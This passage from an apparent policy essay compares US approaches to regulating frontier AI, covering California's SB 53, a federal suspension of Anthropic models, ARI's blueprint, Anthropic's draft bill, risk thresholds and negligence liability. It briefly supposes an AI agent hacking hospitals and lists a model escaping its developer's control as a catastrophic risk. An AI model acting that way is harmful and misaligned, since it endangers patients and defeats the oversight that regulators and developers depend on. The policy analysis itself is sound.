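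They call the act a critical first step, but say California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Almost a year after the law took effect, they still consider some basic questions open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

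So far, California relies more on trusting developers' reports than on verifying them. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports, but gives it no general power to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand the data behind a summary. An official with only a quarterly summary would have had little chance of finding the understatement that METR found in Anthropic's risk report.

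Several contributors to the study now work for organisations with a stake in the subject. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, and people with this expertise are scarce, but their moves are another sign of how few fully independent experts a regulator could call on.

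Ziosi and colleagues do not think regulation should end with SB 53. If the law is meant to produce evidence, it should be judged by whether officials learn things from it that they could not have read in a system card. The quarterly reports on internal use are the most promising part by that standard, because companies rarely publish such information in full.

### Washington intervenes without a licensing law

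The federal government has gone further than any state, although it has less law to guide it. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month.

Federal officials have also asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, which would be 17 July for the model in the example above. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic its framework for judging cyber risks but does not plan to publish the details.

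In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint does not list the releases, so it is hard to know how often this happens, but the suspension of Anthropic's models shows that officials are prepared to act.

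Some secrecy may be justified, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, or help developers train a model to pass it. Semafor's columnist argues that the process is mainly useful for giving the government an early look at new cyber abilities, which it has reason to keep private. He also doubts that anyone yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

Officials could publish the rules while keeping the test questions secret. A developer needs to know which models it must submit, what result would stop a release, who decides, and how to appeal. Without this information, it cannot prepare the right safeguards in advance, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. In Anthropic's case, it is understandable to suspect dislike, because the administration had banned the company from the Pentagon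 in February.

Informal power can also reduce testing. The administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October, the UK's AI Security Institute had resumed its work, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. While the restriction lasted, developers and the public lost one of their few independent sources of evidence.

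### Two proposals for a federal law

ARI's August 2026 blueprint and a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would both replace this improvised system with rules. They differ in how much they would rely on trust in the developer. Politico reported on Anthropic's bill in October, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that it reflected proposals the company had made earlier in the year.

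ARI would have a regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. Each framework would address five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyber attack, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Developers would still propose their own tests and thresholds, but government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and, unlike under SB 53, whether the framework was good enough.

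The blueprint would cover companies that have started training a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better measure than revenue because it would include a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet. The regulator would have to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

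Anthropic's bill would instead set a specific threshold of harm. According to CNA, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses almost the same numbers to define the risks a company must write about.

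The proposals also differ over who must act first in an emergency:

| | ARI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | A federal regulator, with a floor that never falls | The developer tests and discloses; the law fixes the harm that justifies a block |
| Who checks | Government examiners, later joined by accredited private ones | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
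| Who pays the private evaluators | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | Developers may pay them directly, if payment doesn't depend on the result |
| How the government stops a model | Officials issue an order at once and must ask a court to extend it within 72 hours | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge to suspend the model |
| State laws | Stricter state laws remain | Certain state laws, such as California's, would lose force |

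If an AI agent were hacking hospitals on a Friday evening and its developer refused to shut it down, ARI's plan would let officials order a shutdown that night. Anthropic's plan would require them to persuade a judge first. Registered evaluators who found an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it.

On the other hand, Anthropic's bill would prevent a repeat of what happened to the company in June by barring every other part of the federal government from suspending a model. That protection is reasonable, but ARI's plan includes a similar one, since a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to keep an order in force. A quick order followed by a quick hearing is better for software that can act in minutes.

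The word "imminent" may be the biggest weakness in Anthropic's bill. A model that could help make a biological weapon might be on the market for a year before anyone tried to use it for that. The danger would exist the whole time, but officials would struggle to show that an attack was about to happen. The bill is also narrower than the outline Dario Amodei published six weeks later, under which missing safeguards would be enough to stop a sufficiently capable model.

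Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. If Congress passed Anthropic's bill in this form, it could replace duties that California already imposes on developers with a federal power that officials could seldom use.

ARI gives more attention to automated research. Developers would report to the government every quarter on how much of this research AI was doing, and again within four business days of any material change. They would have to use figures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to AI working on its own and the share of its output that a person had reviewed. Such figures would be much better evidence than staff surveys or a model's ratings of its own contribution.

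The main doubt about ARI's plan is whether the government could carry it out. The government would need enough skilled examiners to judge five kinds of danger at several companies, and those companies can pay far more than it can. ARI proposes special hiring powers and would let private examiners take over some of the work only once there were enough good ones. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

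### Fixed levels or the developer's own

Deciding whether a model is too dangerous takes three numbers: the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe, the highest probability of that harm that society will accept, and the test result at which a developer has to act. SB 53 sets the first at harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It gives no number for the second, describing the risk only as "foreseeable and material", and leaves the third to developers.

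The missing probability makes a large difference. If six developers each run an independent 1 in 100 risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 6 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶). If each runs a 1 in 10,000 risk, that chance is about 0.06 per cent. All six could describe accepting either level of risk as responsible risk management.

Legislators are better placed than companies to choose the first two numbers, because the public bears most of the harm. These choices also depend on values, and knowing how a model works gives a developer no special authority on those. A level fixed in law would stop a company from weakening its standard when a rival got ahead, and would let outsiders compare developers.

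The third number is much harder to put in a statute. Tests become outdated within months, and a fixed score could be too strict for one model and too lax for another. AEI concludes that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The difficulties Anthropic and OpenAI have had with their own thresholds support that conclusion.

AEI's point is a good reason not to write test scores into law, but a weaker reason to let developers decide alone whether their scores are good enough. A regulator could set the acceptable risk, let each company propose tests and thresholds to meet it, and reject inadequate proposals. ARI's blueprint comes close to this, although it refers to adequate standards rather than a specific probability. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well, but having to defend an estimate would at least make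 a company reveal its assumptions.

### Where negligence fits

A developer can also owe money to people it harms by failing to take reasonable care. This duty of care is much older than the AI laws and has no threshold of 10^26 training operations or $500 million in revenue, so it could cover a small company or an efficiently trained model that the state laws do not.

Kierans and colleagues explain why a developer can't always defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors did. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, and cargo was lost. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the owner had still breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

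The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million a year and would cut the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an expected loss of $2.5 million a year (0.005 × $500 million), so a court could find that a careful developer would have bought it, even if no rival had. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force because a court may use them to decide what was reasonable.

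Safety frameworks and audits would become evidence in such a case. A developer that ignored its own published threshold would struggle to claim that it had been careful. Under SB 813, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. This seems a sensible balance, because an audit can help a company's defense but can't fully protect it. ARI likewise would not give developers immunity for passing an examination.

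The state AI laws give victims little direct help. Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and private people cannot sue over violations except in whistleblower cases, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York also bars private suits under its act. SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take steps against misuse, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and New York's act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies.

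Negligence law has serious limits as a way of preventing catastrophe. The victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal used the model or when the evidence is on the developer's servers. The largest damages may also be impossible to collect. A company worth $1 billion has little more to lose from a $20 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

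US law caps a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. This helps victims get paid quickly but, as Kierans and colleagues note, does not limit the actual damage. They add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay for harm done with a stolen model it had failed to protect, giving it a financial reason to guard the weights before any regulator inspected them.
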